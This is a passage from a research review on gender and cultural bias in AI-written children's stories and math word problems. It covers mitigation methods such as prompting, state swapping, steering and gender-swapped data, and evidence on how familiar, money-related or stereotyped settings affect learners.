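In their study of bedtime stories for daughters and sons, Muthukumarana and colleagues looked for where in a model the prompt changes the story. They used Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model that processes text in 28 layers, and recorded its internal state, a long list of numbers, at the last word of the prompt. From this state alone, a simple program could distinguish prompts about daughters from prompts about sons with 99.75% to 100% accuracy, depending on the layer. This accuracy is unsurprising, since the prompt states the child's gender.

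Next they tested whether the model's internal state affected the story. They took 96 pairs of prompts that differed only in the child's gender, and replaced the state for a son with the state for a daughter, or the reverse. As a control, they made random changes of the same size. They did this at three layers and counted agency and communion words in the resulting stories, which gave 12 comparisons. The swap did not have a detectably different effect from the random change in any of them (the smallest corrected p-value was 0.74).

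The intervals around these results are more informative than the p-values. Without the swap, stories for sons had about 4.8 more agency words and 9.0 fewer communion words per 1,000 words than stories for daughters. If the state at one of these points had accounted for the whole difference, the swap should have reversed it. Taken one at a time, the 95% intervals allow for a shift of at most about half the agency difference and a fifth of the communion difference.

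This doesn't mean that the child's gender had no effect, since the original prompts differed in nothing else. The swap changed the state at only one word of the prompt and one layer at a time. The prompt still contained the child's gender, which the model could use again while writing every later word.

Swapping states can work on a different task, the two-option questions. When Veselovsky and colleagues tried it in Gemma 2 9B, the model switched to the local answer at some of the middle layers. There the answer came immediately after the swapped state, whereas a bedtime story continues for more than a hundred words. The null result therefore rules out one simple explanation in one small model, but not a mechanism spread over many words or layers, and it is little evidence about larger models.

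### Asking for balance and feeding back an explanation

The simplest remedy is to ask for diversity. Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, compared such a request with their own method, Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Explanation (BAME). They used 25 groups of occupations and three models from 2024. Each request was for 24 stories about people in one group, and each model received three versions:

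1. The plain request asked for characters with an ethnicity and a gender.
2. The balanced request asked for "an equal and balanced proportion" of both.
3. For BAME, the researchers counted the characters from the plain request, showed the model the totals and asked it to explain them. They then put the explanation into a new request for balanced stories.

The table gives the share of occupation groups with exactly 12 women and 12 men.

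| Model | Plain request | Balanced request | BAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | 64% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 84% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 44% | 32% |

BAME did best only with Claude. With GPT-4 Turbo it did worse than the plain request, and women outnumbered men in all the unequal groups. The target is also strict, since this table counts a 13–11 split as a failure even though it would not harm a class. Tossing a coin for each character would produce a 12–12 split only 16% of the time, so all three models were already balancing genders under the plain request.

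Ethnicity left more room for improvement. The researchers aimed for a quarter each of European, African, Hispanic, and Asian or Pacific Islander characters. They chose this target, and it doesn't match any particular school. By this standard, the plain request produced too many Asian characters and too few African and Hispanic ones. For GPT-4 Turbo, the share of characters who would have to change group to reach the target fell from 23.5% with the plain request to 20.3% with BAME, an improvement of less than one character in a batch of 24.

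Combinations of ethnicity and gender changed more. With the balanced request, Claude's most common combination appeared at 1.8 times its target share and the rarest at 0.5 times. With BAME, the figures were 1.3 and 0.7. But the BAME request also asked for balanced genders "within each ethnicity", which the balanced request didn't. Those three words could have produced much of the gain without any explanation from the model. Adding them to the balanced request would have tested this.

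The models' explanations are weak evidence about what causes their defaults. Claude's explanation for its White and Asian managers was Western media and literature, and Llama's was that it might have been correcting a historical imbalance. Dimgba and colleagues rightly treat these explanations as text that may help people write better prompts, without assuming that the models reason as people do.

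The evidence on roles is limited. Claude's descriptions of Asian characters shifted from words such as "patient" and "explained" to "optimized" and "led". That suggests more active roles, but the researchers don't report how often each group led or needed help. Stereotypes can remain even when groups are represented more equally, as they did in the biographies that Mickel and colleagues studied. A vague request can even add stereotypes, as it did in the token openings of the "culturally responsive" biology questions.

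The researchers gave both the plain and the BAME stories full marks for coherence, but most of these stories had only one to three sentences, which left little room for incoherence. When the researchers asked for a single story, they often got more than 800 words. A teacher can balance names across a batch of short word problems this way, but the ratings don't show whether the method would work for longer stories.

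### Swapping genders in the examples

Developers can also change a model's training data. Chance, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Will the Prince Get True Love's Kiss?*, swapped words such as "king" and "queen" in a set of 278 fairy tales with 10,580 comprehension questions. They kept the characters' names, so Cinderella could become "he". Then they trained T5, a small older model, to answer the questions.

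After training on the original tales, T5 scored 65.3 out of 100 on original test questions and 64.4 on gender-swapped ones. After training on an even mix of original and gender-swapped tales, it scored 65.0 and 65.1. The mix nearly closed a small gap while lowering the score on original questions by only 0.3 points. However, these scores measure how well a model understands a story in which the princess does the rescuing, so they don't show whether it would write such a story.

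For writing, the researchers used GPT-3.5 without training it, showing it either an original or a swapped passage and asking for a new fairy tale inspired by it. One person scored 30 pairs of stories. The average score rose from 4.9 to 5.7 out of 6 with the swapped passages, and the deduction for reinforcing stereotypes fell from 0.17 points to zero. Descriptions also focused less on looks and more on personality, so the change went beyond the number of girls in the stories.

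Less than a quarter of the improvement came from the stereotype score. The largest part came from fewer contradictions in the plot. There is no obvious reason why replacing a king with a queen would make a plot more logical. With 30 pairs and a single rater, chance or the rater's expectations could explain much of the result.

Automatic swapping can also introduce the bias it is supposed to remove. When GPT-3.5 rewrote the tales, it sometimes changed the plot. In one tale, the hero went to war, but his female replacement avoided it. Replacing words from a fixed list prevents such changes but doesn't remove stereotypes that depend on the plot.

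### Naming the country and supplying local details

Stating the country in the prompt is the most effective way to get local answers, but it makes stories more alike. Veselovsky and colleagues compared it with steering, which changes the model's internal state. They recorded the states for prompts with and without a country, then added the difference while the model wrote. The table gives results for Gemma 2 9B. The similarity score is averaged over stories in five languages, and a lower score means the stories are more varied.

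| Method | Local city chosen | Local name chosen | Similarity of stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| No country stated | 43% | 61% | 0.33 |
| Country stated | 100% | 91% | 0.37 |
| Steering | 80% | 74% | 0.34 |

Another language model rated the stories with a stated country as more stereotypical than either of the other groups. Steering kept most of the variety but produced fewer local answers. GPT-4o's stories became only slightly more alike when the prompt stated the country (0.317 to 0.324), so stating the country may reduce variety only slightly in larger models.

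Khanuja and colleagues also got good results from steering. Their index, which is 0 when all 22 countries appear equally and higher when a few dominate, fell from 0.333 with no country stated to 0.115 with a stated country, and to about 0.05 with steering. But part of that drop follows from the method, because steering acts on the same internal features that the index is based on. In a more independent check, a panel of two language models rated steering as more culturally faithful than a stated country in 48% of comparisons, and less faithful in 24%.

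The panel also found that steering brought up rarer cultural details. Such details may suit a novelist, but a rare custom could confuse a child even in the country it comes from. Neither team measured which characters lead and which need help. Steering also requires access to a model's internals, which a teacher using a chatbot doesn't have.

A teacher can supply local material. Veselovsky and colleagues tested this by putting one word, such as a local dish, city or currency, in front of the question. This closed much of the gap between prompts with and without a stated country, so even a small cue can bring out local information the model already contains. They didn't check whether the added word made stories more stereotyped, and a single word gives much less context than a menu or a bus timetable.

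Real documents probably matter most where a model has learned little, because no cue can bring out a fact it never learned. The steering experiments covered well-documented countries such as Japan and Mexico, whereas OLMo had memorized no clothing items for most of the 110 nationalities studied. Azime and colleagues avoided this problem for names by having volunteers compile lists, and students can also choose names and topics themselves. The prompt has to assign the roles as well, because a problem that uses real fares from Nairobi can still have Amina ask Emily for help with the sum.

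## How learners respond to unfamiliar or stereotyped settings

Most of the evidence on whether a setting can harm a learner comes from exercises, tests and instructions that people wrote, much of it before language models existed. A child who doesn't know what a tip is will have the same trouble with Maya's lunch bill whether a person or a model wrote the problem. But a result applies to AI-written text only if the text contains what the experiment tested, at a similar strength. An experiment in which researchers tell women that men are better at mathematics is weak evidence about a worksheet in which the boys play football. The learners also have to be similar, and the unfamiliar details have to remain after the teacher edits the text.

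A setting might affect learning in at least four ways. Children may spend effort picturing an unfamiliar scene. A story about money may affect poorer and richer children differently. The setting may make children care more or less about the work, and a stereotype may lower their performance. The audits by Suchdev and Lovato and by Vassel and colleagues cite some of these mechanisms but didn't test learners.

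### Sums in the street and at school

The best-known evidence for familiar settings comes from *Mathematics in the streets and in schools* (Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann, 1985), which studied five street vendors aged 9 to 15 in Recife, Brazil. Interviewers posing as customers asked the children 63 questions about prices and change. Within a week, the same interviewer gave each child a formal test that reused sums from the street, some as word problems and some as bare sums. The tests had 99 questions in all.

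| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Sale on the street | 98.2% |
| Word problem | 73.7% |
| Bare sum | 36.8% |

On the street, the children mostly multiplied by repeated addition. When a customer wanted ten coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each, a 12-year-old added the price of three coconuts at a time (105, 210, 315), then the price of one more to reach 350. In the formal test, the children tried to follow school procedures and often mixed up those for addition and multiplication. They always took the formal test second, so practice should have raised their scores, which makes the drop more convincing.

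But a sale differs from a test in more than its setting. The children knew their goods and prices, and a mistake could cost them money. Comparing the two parts of the formal test is more useful for written exercises. There, a story doubled the share of correct answers. But the comparison is between problems with and without a story, so it doesn't show that a familiar story works better than an unfamiliar one.

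In *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) tested 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi, India, and 471 schoolchildren with no selling experience. Undercover buyers asked the working children for unusual quantities, such as 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, and paid the 37-rupee total with a 200-rupee note. In Kolkata, at least 95% of the children got each sale right by their second try. On a standard school test, only 32% of the same children could divide a three-digit number by a one-digit number.

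In Delhi, the researchers also isolated the effect of the story by reading out addition and multiplication problems and randomly varying whether a child heard a bare calculation or the same numbers in a concrete setting.

| Children | Bare sum | Same numbers in a concrete setting |
|---|---|---|
| Work in a market | 64% | 72% |
| Don't work in a market | 78% | 73% |

The concrete setting helped the working children and hurt the others. The children who didn't work led by 14 points on bare sums but by only one when the sums had a setting. A test maker who removed every story to be fair would therefore have made the working children look much weaker. The 8-point gain is also a more realistic estimate of what a familiar setting can do than the 37 points from Recife, because it comes from a random comparison of hundreds of children.

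Unfamiliar details lowered accuracy even among experienced sellers. When Banerjee and colleagues described imaginary sales to 400 working children in Delhi, 96% could work out the bill for goods they sold at their usual price, and 88% could when the price was different. Adding a second item lowered the share to 69%, and it fell to 61% when the two goods also had an unfamiliar pricing scheme, such as a price per piece for something the children normally sold by weight. The changes of price and scheme each lowered the share by 8 or 9 points, compared with 19 for the extra item, which required more calculation. Some of the first drop may have occurred because children who sell at one price all day know the common totals by heart.

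The non-working children in the study evidently understood stories about markets but had no quick method of mental calculation. The study's most quoted figure, which is easy to misread, comes from a word problem in which a boy called Vishal goes to the market with 200 rupees and buys two vegetables. Without pen and paper, 36% of working children and 1% of non-working children calculated on the first try what he had left. In an earlier part of the study, 96% of non-working children used pen and paper on the school test, and non-working children with paper and unlimited time solved 96% of imaginary market problems.

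A hint to think of a bare sum in a familiar context didn't help the working children either. Their accuracy was 2 percentage points lower with the hint (95% confidence interval for the change, −9 to 5). Familiarity seems to help when the child has practiced that calculation in that setting, and mentioning the setting doesn't give them that practice.

Schooling didn't carry over to the market much either. *Candy Selling and Math Learning*, Geoffrey Saxe's study of child candy sellers in Brazil, found that sellers who had been to school used some limited parts of school mathematics in their trade. In Delhi, working children who were still in school did almost twice as well on abstract problems as those who had left, but no better on the problem about Vishal.

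### Familiar stories and mental effort

Reading research gives more direct evidence that an unfamiliar setting makes a text harder to understand. In 1979, Margaret Steffensen and colleagues gave Indian and American readers two letters, one about an Indian wedding and one about an American wedding. People read the letter about their own customs faster and remembered more of it. They also reinterpreted details of the other letter. For example, the American bride wore her grandmother's dress, which American readers took as a treasured heirloom, but one Indian reader recalled it as old and out of fashion.

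Knowledge of a topic can matter more than reading ability. Donna Recht and Lauren Leslie (1988) had 64 junior high school students read an account of half an inning of baseball. Weak readers who knew the game well remembered more than strong readers who didn't. A worksheet that relied on the rules of baseball would put many children in Karachi or Palermo at the same disadvantage as those strong readers.

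These readers had to remember a whole text, whereas a pupil solving a word problem mainly needs the quantities and how they relate. A pupil can work out how much the wedding cost without understanding the meaning of the grandmother's dress. The effect on word problems should therefore be smaller, except where the calculation depends on a custom, such as tipping.

Ntumi and colleagues (2026) tested word problems directly with 160 upper primary and junior high school students in Ghana. One group received problems with culturally familiar settings and the other received unfamiliar ones. The average scores were 7.21 and 5.83. The usual way to express such a difference is Cohen's d:

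> d = (mean of one group − mean of the other) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The published means and standard deviations give an effect size of about 0.85 (1.38 ÷ 1.62), slightly below the reported 0.89. Either value is very large for a change of setting. At 0.85, the average student given familiar problems would outscore about 80% of the students given unfamiliar ones.

This quasi-experiment did not fully randomize assignment, so the groups may have differed beforehand. The comparison is also fair only if the two sets of problems were equally difficult in their mathematics and language. The Indian experiment, which kept the numbers the same and assigned children at random, found a much smaller effect, though it compared a story problem with a sum without a story.

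The result for language skills also fits poorly with the mental-effort explanation. If a familiar setting helps mainly by reducing the effort of understanding the text, weak readers should benefit most, but students with better language skills gained more (p = 0.039). Perhaps the weakest readers couldn't follow either version well enough for the setting to matter. Ntumi and colleagues report scores, confidence, motivation and anxiety but no measure of mental effort, so their study is better evidence that familiar settings help than that they help by reducing mental effort.

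### Lifts and social class

Some children recognize every object in a problem but still misjudge what the examiner wants. Barry Cooper and Máiréad Dunne's *Assessing Children's Mathematical Knowledge* (2000), a study of pupils taking England's national tests, compares "realistic" questions, which describe everyday situations, with purely mathematical ones. Relative to children from professional and managerial families, working-class children did worse on the realistic questions than on the mathematical ones.

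In one question, a lift carries up to 14 people, and 269 people want to go up in the morning rush. The pupil has to say how many times the lift must go up. Dividing gives 19.2, and the expected answer is 20. To reach it, the pupil has to recognise that a lift can't make a fifth of a trip, but ignore the possibility that it may leave half empty or that some people will take the stairs.

Cooper and Dunne interviewed pupils as they worked and found that working-class children more often used everyday knowledge on test questions meant to be answered without it. Some could do the mathematics once the interviewer prompted them to reconsider, so a wrong answer didn't always mean the child lacked the skill.

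This is a different problem from an unfamiliar setting, and localization wouldn't solve it. If the lift were in an office block in Lahore, the pupil would still be unsure how much of real life to include. A more detailed and lifelike story from a language model could even make the problem worse by giving the pupil more real-world considerations to take seriously.

### Questions about money

Poorer pupils might do relatively well on problems about money because they have to think about money more. In *Math items about real-world content lower test-scores of students*, Muskens, Frankenhuis and Borghans (2024) predicted this effect for questions about money, food and social relationships, then tested the prediction on TIMSS mathematics results from 58 countries in 2007 and 2011. They measured social class by the number of books in a pupil's home.

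The results went the other way. After allowing for overall ability, pupils with the fewest books did worse on these questions than pupils with the most. The study expresses the gap as an odds ratio, which for pupils of equal ability is:

> odds ratio = (poorer pupils right × richer pupils wrong) ÷ (poorer pupils wrong × richer pupils right)

A ratio of 1 means no gap. If 45 of 100 poorer pupils and 50 of 100 equally able richer pupils answer a question correctly, the ratio is (45 × 50) ÷ (55 × 50), or 0.82.

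Muskens and colleagues found an odds ratio of 0.82 in grade 4 and 0.84 in grade 8. The grade 4 ratio means that the odds of a correct answer were 18% lower, although the paper describes this as an 18% lower chance. If the chance was 50%, it would fall to 45%, a drop of 5 percentage points, or a tenth. That is still a meaningful disadvantage if a test contains many such questions. Food was an exception in grade 8, where pupils with fewer books had the advantage, with a ratio of 1.15.

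The questions on these themes were also longer, averaging 21 words compared with 15 for other word problems, and more of them required reasoning and a written answer. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for these differences, but they didn't write matched questions, so an unmeasured difference could still explain part of it.

*Fictional Money, Real Costs* (Duquennois, 2022) uses a stronger design to study questions about money. TIMSS randomly assigns pupils different booklets, some of which contain more questions about money than others. For pupils whose parents had less education than the national median, raising the share of money questions by 10 percentage points lowered scores by 0.026 standard deviations relative to other pupils. That is about 6% of the score gap between the two groups, and would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 49th.

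Duquennois's *Online Appendix for Fictional Money, Real Costs* reports that disadvantaged 4th graders fell a further 1.2 percentage points behind other pupils on a money question, after adjustments for difficulty, topic and format. They also fell 0.9 points further behind on each of the next four questions, even though those questions needn't mention money. Over 100 money questions, this adds up to about one lost correct answer on the money questions themselves and as many as three or four on the questions that follow.

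Duquennois attributes the later losses mainly to attention capture, the idea that a reminder of money sets off distracting thoughts in people who are short of it. Tiredness may also contribute, since a pupil who has struggled with one question may do worse on the next. Duquennois estimates that tiredness accounts for about a third of the later loss. The data fit attention capture, but nobody recorded what the pupils were thinking about.

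An unfamiliar currency is an unlikely explanation, because TIMSS uses an invented one, the zed, that is equally foreign to everyone. In one question, a boy has a table of four children's savings in zeds and has to pick the matching graph. The pupil doesn't buy anything or need to know what a zed is worth. A model that changes dollars to rupees would therefore not fix this problem.

Duquennois also compared similar questions with and without money on ASSISTments, a US homework platform. In one pair, Tiffany has 8 new Instagram followers and gains 2 more a day, while Jane has earned $60 washing cars and earns $5 more an hour. Both questions require an equation of the same form, but with different numbers. A language model could write closer pairs, with identical numbers and sentence lengths, so repeating the experiment would take little work.

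School averages from Mexico point the same way but are less precise. A 10-point rise in the share of money questions was associated with scores 0.126 standard deviations lower in the most disadvantaged schools, relative to the most advantaged. For all schools below the median, the estimate was 0.025 with a standard error of 0.015, which could be due to chance. *Money problems* (2022), a summary by the American Economic Association, reports a simulation for Mexico City's high school placement exam. Cutting the share of money questions by 10 points would have made 128 more students eligible for high school. About 250,000 students take that exam each year, so the overall effect is tiny.

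Both TIMSS studies use the 2011 test, so they don't independently confirm each other. They also don't distinguish luxuries from necessities. One Mexican question is about telephone, electricity and water bills, which poor families have to pay too. So the evidence doesn't show that Maya's $20 lunch would do more harm than a bus fare. A teacher who asked a model for realistic problems about tight budgets might cause the same distraction.

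Stories about buying and selling helped the Indian market children, which seems to contradict these findings. Practice may explain the difference, since selling onions every day trains a child to calculate prices, and living in a family that worries about rent doesn't. If so, a setting helps when the child has already done that kind of calculation in it, and the theme's relevance to the child's social group matters much less.

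### How much test-bias statistics attribute to the setting

Muskens and colleagues also checked 161 questions for differential item functioning, as test makers do. They used the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio, which compares poorer and richer pupils within each level of total score and combines the results.

| Kind of question | Average odds ratio for poorer pupils |
|---|---|
| Money, food or social relationships | 0.91 |
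| Other word problems | 1.02 |
| Mathematical notation only | 1.06 |

Ratios between about 0.65 and 1.53 are negligible under a convention from the US testing company ETS. All three averages are well inside this range, but individual questions ranged from 0.57 to 1.56, so at least one was outside it at each end. The setting slightly shifts the results of many questions, but on these themes the shift is rarely large enough to make a test maker discard a question.

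These ratios can understate a general problem because the comparison assumes that the total score measures ability fairly, but the total includes the questions about money and food. If these questions lower a poorer pupil's total, the analysis compares that pupil with richer pupils who are less able, which hides part of the gap. Muskens and colleagues acknowledge this. If every question in a test were unfair to the same degree, the ratios would show no bias.

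The statistic also can't show why a question is harder for one group. A low ratio on a problem about savings might come from the word "savings", a long sentence or the type of graph. To attribute the low ratio to the setting, researchers have to rewrite the question with a different setting and test it again.

### Personalized algebra

Some of the better evidence from lessons rather than tests is about personalization, which means changing an exercise to fit a learner's interests or background. In 2013, Candace Walkington published a trial with 145 ninth graders learning algebra with Cognitive Tutor, a computer program that gives hints and tracks each student's progress. For one unit, a randomly chosen half of the students got the normal story problems, and the others got matched problems about their own interests, such as sports, music or movies.

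Students with personalized problems worked faster and more accurately in that unit. The benefit was largest for students who had been struggling and for the skill of turning a story into an equation. After the program returned to normal problems, the students who had received personalized ones were still better at writing equations, even for more complex stories. This is good evidence of learning, because a setting that only made the current problem easier would not have helped them later.

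Students improved mainly at writing equations, which suggests that familiar stories helped them see how the quantities were related. A student who follows a football team, for example, already knows how points add up over a season. If students had only tried harder because they liked the topic, one would expect gains in every step, including solving the equation.

Other trials found no benefit from personalizing problems. Eric Bates and Lynda Wiest (2004) gave 4th graders textbook problems, some in their original form and some rewritten to match interests the children had listed. Strong and weak readers alike scored practically the same on both kinds. Adding a child's favorite food to a problem doesn't give the child any more knowledge of the quantities involved, so this result is compatible with Walkington's findings. Bates and Wiest's problems are also closer than Walkington's to what a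 teacher gets by asking a chatbot to mention skateboarding.

Neither trial tested adapting problems to students' culture. A student's stated interest in music describes that student, but a model given only "a girl from Karachi" has to infer her interests from her group. Walkington's result therefore supports asking students what they like more than it supports adapting problems to their nationality.

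Students say they prefer familiar settings. In the Ghanaian study, cultural familiarity predicted higher engagement, lower anxiety and a stronger sense that the problems were relevant. But students who find problems easier are also likely to report more confidence, so these answers don't show whether interest raised scores or the reverse.

### Belonging

A pupil might follow a story easily and still conclude that the subject is for other people. The best-known experiments on belonging left the exercises unchanged. Gregory Walton and Geoffrey Cohen (2011) had first-year college students read that worries about fitting in are common and usually pass. Among the 92 participants, this raised Black students' grades over the next three years and halved the gap between them and White students.

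A much larger trial by Walton and colleagues (2023), with 26,911 students at 22 US colleges, found a more limited benefit. A short online version before the start of college made students more likely to complete the first year full time, especially in groups that had historically been less likely to do so. It worked only where the college gave those groups opportunities to belong. This supports the idea that a sense of belonging affects how students do, but the trial tested a reassuring message about college life, not the content of word problems.

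Sapna Cheryan and colleagues (2009) varied objects in a computer science room that had nothing to do with computing, just as a character's name in a word problem has nothing to do with fractions. Women were less interested in computer science than men were when the room contained a *Star Trek* poster and video games, but equally interested when it contained a nature poster and phone books.

But the experiment measured interest immediately afterward, in adults who were considering a whole field. A single worksheet without a Vietnamese name probably has no measurable effect on a Vietnamese American child. If omission does harm, it probably does so over years of worksheets, and testing this would require randomly assigning classes to different materials for a long time. These belonging studies make the harm plausible but can't be used to estimate its size.

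### The first stereotype threat experiments

Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson proposed the theory of stereotype threat in 1995. *Chronic Stereotype Threat Is Associated With Mathematical Achievement* summarizes their best-known experiment, in which Black students attempted questions from the Graduate Record Examination, a US graduate admissions test. Those who believed the test measured their verbal ability solved fewer questions than those who believed it didn't.

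Later experiments extended the theory to mathematics. In one that *Does Stereotype Threat Affect Men in Language Domains?* describes as a classic, female university students did worse on a hard mathematics test after being reminded of the stereotype that men are better at the subject. According to the theory, knowing that others believe a stereotype can hurt students' performance even if they don't believe it themselves, because worrying about confirming it takes attention away from the test. The effect should therefore be strongest on difficult tests.

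Vassel and colleagues cite two experiments with subtler cues. In one, women who had briefly seen words such as "lipstick" and "dress" said they preferred the arts to mathematics more strongly. In the other, Asian American women did better on a mathematics test after a reminder that they were Asian and worse after a reminder that they were women. If cues this small had reliable effects, stories in which girls bake might also affect learners.

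The second of these experiments has not replicated well. Two teams repeated it in 2014. One found the pattern only after leaving out women who didn't know the stereotypes, and the other didn't find it.

### Larger tests of stereotype threat

Researchers still disagree about how reliable the stereotype threat effect is. *Stereotype threat effects on deaf and hard-of-hearing college students’ mathematics performance* describes it as "consistently" shown in studies. *Protocol for a meta-analysis of stereotype threat in African Americans* cites one review in which only 78 of 181 results (43.1%) were statistically significant, and another in which 49.2% were.

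These percentages can't settle the question, because 43% could come from a small real effect in studies with too few participants, or from journals that prefer positive results. It looks like support because only a few percent of results would be significant by chance if the effect didn't exist and every result were published.

Reviews of research on stereotype threat that checked for publication bias have found signs of it. Paulette Flore and Jelte Wicherts (2015) combined studies of schoolgirls and found an average effect of −0.22 standard deviations on test performance, but small studies with large effects seemed to be overrepresented. Oren Shewach, Paul Sackett and Sander Quint (2019) considered only conditions that could occur in a real high-stakes test, which rules out telling test-takers that one group does worse. The average effect was −0.14 standard deviations, and they concluded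 that the effect on real tests is between negligible and small.

A registered report avoids publication bias because a journal accepts the study before anyone knows the results. Flore and colleagues (2018) ran one with 2,064 Dutch high school students. Girls did no worse on a mathematics test under stereotype threat, even those who should be most vulnerable according to the theory, such as girls who were anxious about mathematics.

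*Stereotype threat, gender and mathematics attainment* tested a cue closer in strength to a detail in a worksheet. An earlier analysis had suggested that women would do better if tests asked for their gender at the end instead of the beginning. The researchers varied where the gender question appeared in the 2019 UK Junior Mathematical Challenge, a school contest, and found no effect. The girls in this sample were strong at mathematics and outscored the boys, but some earlier research suggests that such girls should be more sensitive to the threat.

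In the Delhi study, Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether working children do badly on abstract sums because they think of themselves as bad at school. They randomly divided 372 of the children into a control group and three groups that they tried to reassure by starting with market problems, using encouraging language, or doing both. All three groups reported less stress than the control group, though only the drop for starting with market problems was statistically significant. None did significantly better at subtraction, and the confidence intervals rule out improvements larger than about 0.2 standard deviations.

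Stereotype threat is a weak basis for predicting that AI-written stories will lower test scores. The original experiments used direct statements about a test or a group, and larger studies mostly found small effects or none. A story in which Maria needs help with fractions is a milder cue than most of those statements, though a pupil might read many such stories.

Text with stereotyped content could also affect learning by suggesting whom a subject is for. Jessica Good, Julie Woodzicka and Lylan Wingfield (2010) gave high school students the same chemistry lesson with different photographs. Girls understood the lesson better with pictures of female scientists than male ones, and boys showed the opposite pattern. The experiment is one of the closest matches to an illustrated worksheet, but it was small. Even if the effect is real, a mixture of men and women would be the sensible choice, because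 replacing all the men with women would help girls at the expense of boys.

None of this clears the stories that Shieh and colleagues collected, because pupils' test scores can't show whether such stories lower teachers' expectations.

### What an unfamiliar setting can teach

Worksheets with unfamiliar settings can also benefit pupils. Rudine Sims Bishop, a scholar of children's literature, argued in 1990 that children need books that serve as mirrors, in which they see themselves, and as windows onto other people's lives. Children from a majority group who find only mirrors may come to think of everyone else as an exception.

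The Indian study supports using varied settings to help pupils learn mathematics. Working children could calculate in a market but struggled with school sums, and the other children had the opposite problem. Each group had learned arithmetic in one kind of setting and couldn't use it well elsewhere. Exercises that always match a pupil's home life might likewise teach skills that the pupil can't use well in other settings. Banerjee and colleagues call for lessons that connect the two kinds of mathematics, but didn't test any.

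Money also belongs in the curriculum. Duquennois told the AEA that a test of whether students can apply mathematics to money has to contain questions about money. Muskens and colleagues reach the same conclusion, and suggest extra guidance from teachers instead of removing the questions. They also cite an experiment with 4th and 6th graders in which more vivid everyday examples improved understanding of the problem but led to more arithmetic errors. A teacher introducing percentages might accept the extra errors for the sake of better understanding, but an examiner testing multiplication probably wouldn't.

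The effect of an unfamiliar setting therefore depends on the purpose of the exercise. On a test, having to work out what a garage sale is lowers a pupil's score for reasons unrelated to mathematics. In a lesson, the teacher can explain it, and the pupils learn something about how other families live. Teaching pupils about other cultures through word problems is a reasonable aim, but there isn't much evidence that it works, and none of these experiments measured what pupils learned this way. The benefit also depends on the setting being accurate, and an egg hunt is not an Eid tradition.

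Some of this difficulty can easily be avoided by explaining the unfamiliar custom rather than removing it. In Maya's problem, she just "leaves a 20% tip". If she instead paid the bill and then gave the waiter an extra 20% of it as a tip, a child who had never heard of tipping could do the calculation and would also learn what a tip is.

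## Classroom studies of AI-written problems

The earlier experiments mostly used exercises that people wrote. Several newer studies have given students problems written by language models, but nearly all of them test personalization, meaning whether a problem about something a student likes works better than an ordinary one. They offer only indirect evidence on whether a skewed set of names and roles leaves students worse off.

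### Superman and the milk bottles

*EDUMATH* (Christ, Molitz and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-written math problems with human-written ones in two US elementary schools. The system combines Qwen 3 30B, an open model, with a filter trained on teachers' ratings to discard weak problems. A good problem had to have one answer, come with a correct and readable solution, suit a classroom and fit the state's mathematics standards. The listed reasons for calling a problem unsuitable included unrealistic stories and inappropriate material, but not who appears in the problem or in what role, so a set in which every main character is a boy could pass.

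Each worksheet had one problem of each kind, and teachers screened all the worksheets before students saw them. The students solved both problems, then wrote which one they liked better and why.

| | School 1 | School 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 82 fourth graders | 12 third to fifth graders getting extra help with mathematics |
| Topic of the AI-written problem | One for everyone each week, based on what teachers thought students liked | A different one for each student, based on a survey of their interests |
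| Solved the human-written problem | 68.2% | 73.7% |
| Solved the AI-written problem | 70.6% | 68.4% |
| Preferred the AI-written problem | 64.0% | 94.7% |

The differences in solve rates are small enough to be due to chance. At School 2, students completed only 19 worksheets, so the two percentages represent 14 and 13 correct answers. The preference there is less likely to be due to chance, since 11 of the 12 students chose the AI-written problem. Both findings also appear in the 2026 version of *EDUMATH* by Christ, Molitz and colleagues, published at a computational linguistics conference.

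Students probably preferred the AI-written problems more for their topics than for the model's writing. Only those problems matched the students' interests, and the topic was the most common reason for preferring them. In the sample worksheet, the human-written problem is 59 words long and is about how many milk bottles two boys have collected for recycling. The AI-written one is 40 words long and is about how many dog bones Superman has found for Krypto. Students might have liked the Superman problem just as much if a teacher had written it.

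Superman finds the bones in the Fortress of Solitude and at the Daily Planet, places that mean nothing to a child who doesn't know the character, though such a child can still add 15 and 25. At School 1, 36% of the answers favored the human-written problem, and about 18% of the students were still learning English. If the students who preferred the human-written problem were mostly new to American popular culture, choosing one topic for everyone helped some students at the expense of others. Christ and colleagues can't check this because, to protect students' privacy, they reported demographic information only for whole schools.

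### What seven teachers corrected

Walkington and colleagues watched seven US teachers personalize problems for their own 7th grade classes. The teachers used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to rewrite 143 problems from their mathematics curriculum around interests such as sports, food and video games. The researchers then collected reactions from the 521 students who took part.

The first version of a problem was often not good enough. The teachers sent 415 follow-up requests, about three per problem. The table shows some of their reasons, which can overlap.

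| Reason for the request | Example | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher wanted a particular reference | Changing one flavor of chips to another | 105 |
| The numbers or quantities were unrealistic | A car that broke the speed limit, in a problem originally about a plane | 92 |
| The situation was unrealistic | 7th graders shopping for curtain rods | 64 |
| The text was hard to read | Too many words | 27 |
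| The mathematics was unclear or at the wrong level | Decimals missing from the new version | 16 |
| The content was inappropriate or biased | A story that tracked a person's weight | 9 |

In one of the biased outputs, ChatGPT turned a problem about a boy and a girl into one about two boys. The teacher could see this small omission because the original problem included a girl, but a teacher who asks for a new problem has no original to compare it with.

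The nine requests show how often teachers objected, which may differ from how often the outputs were biased. Other teachers might catch less bias, since these teachers had received training that covered it and the researchers commented on bias in their problems between the two writing sessions.

The teachers' knowledge of their students' interests was also limited. One asked ChatGPT whether esports has an app. The suggestion described in Aniefuna's *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?* is a poor one because Minecraft's world is made of blocks. A teacher who had never seen the game might have accepted it.

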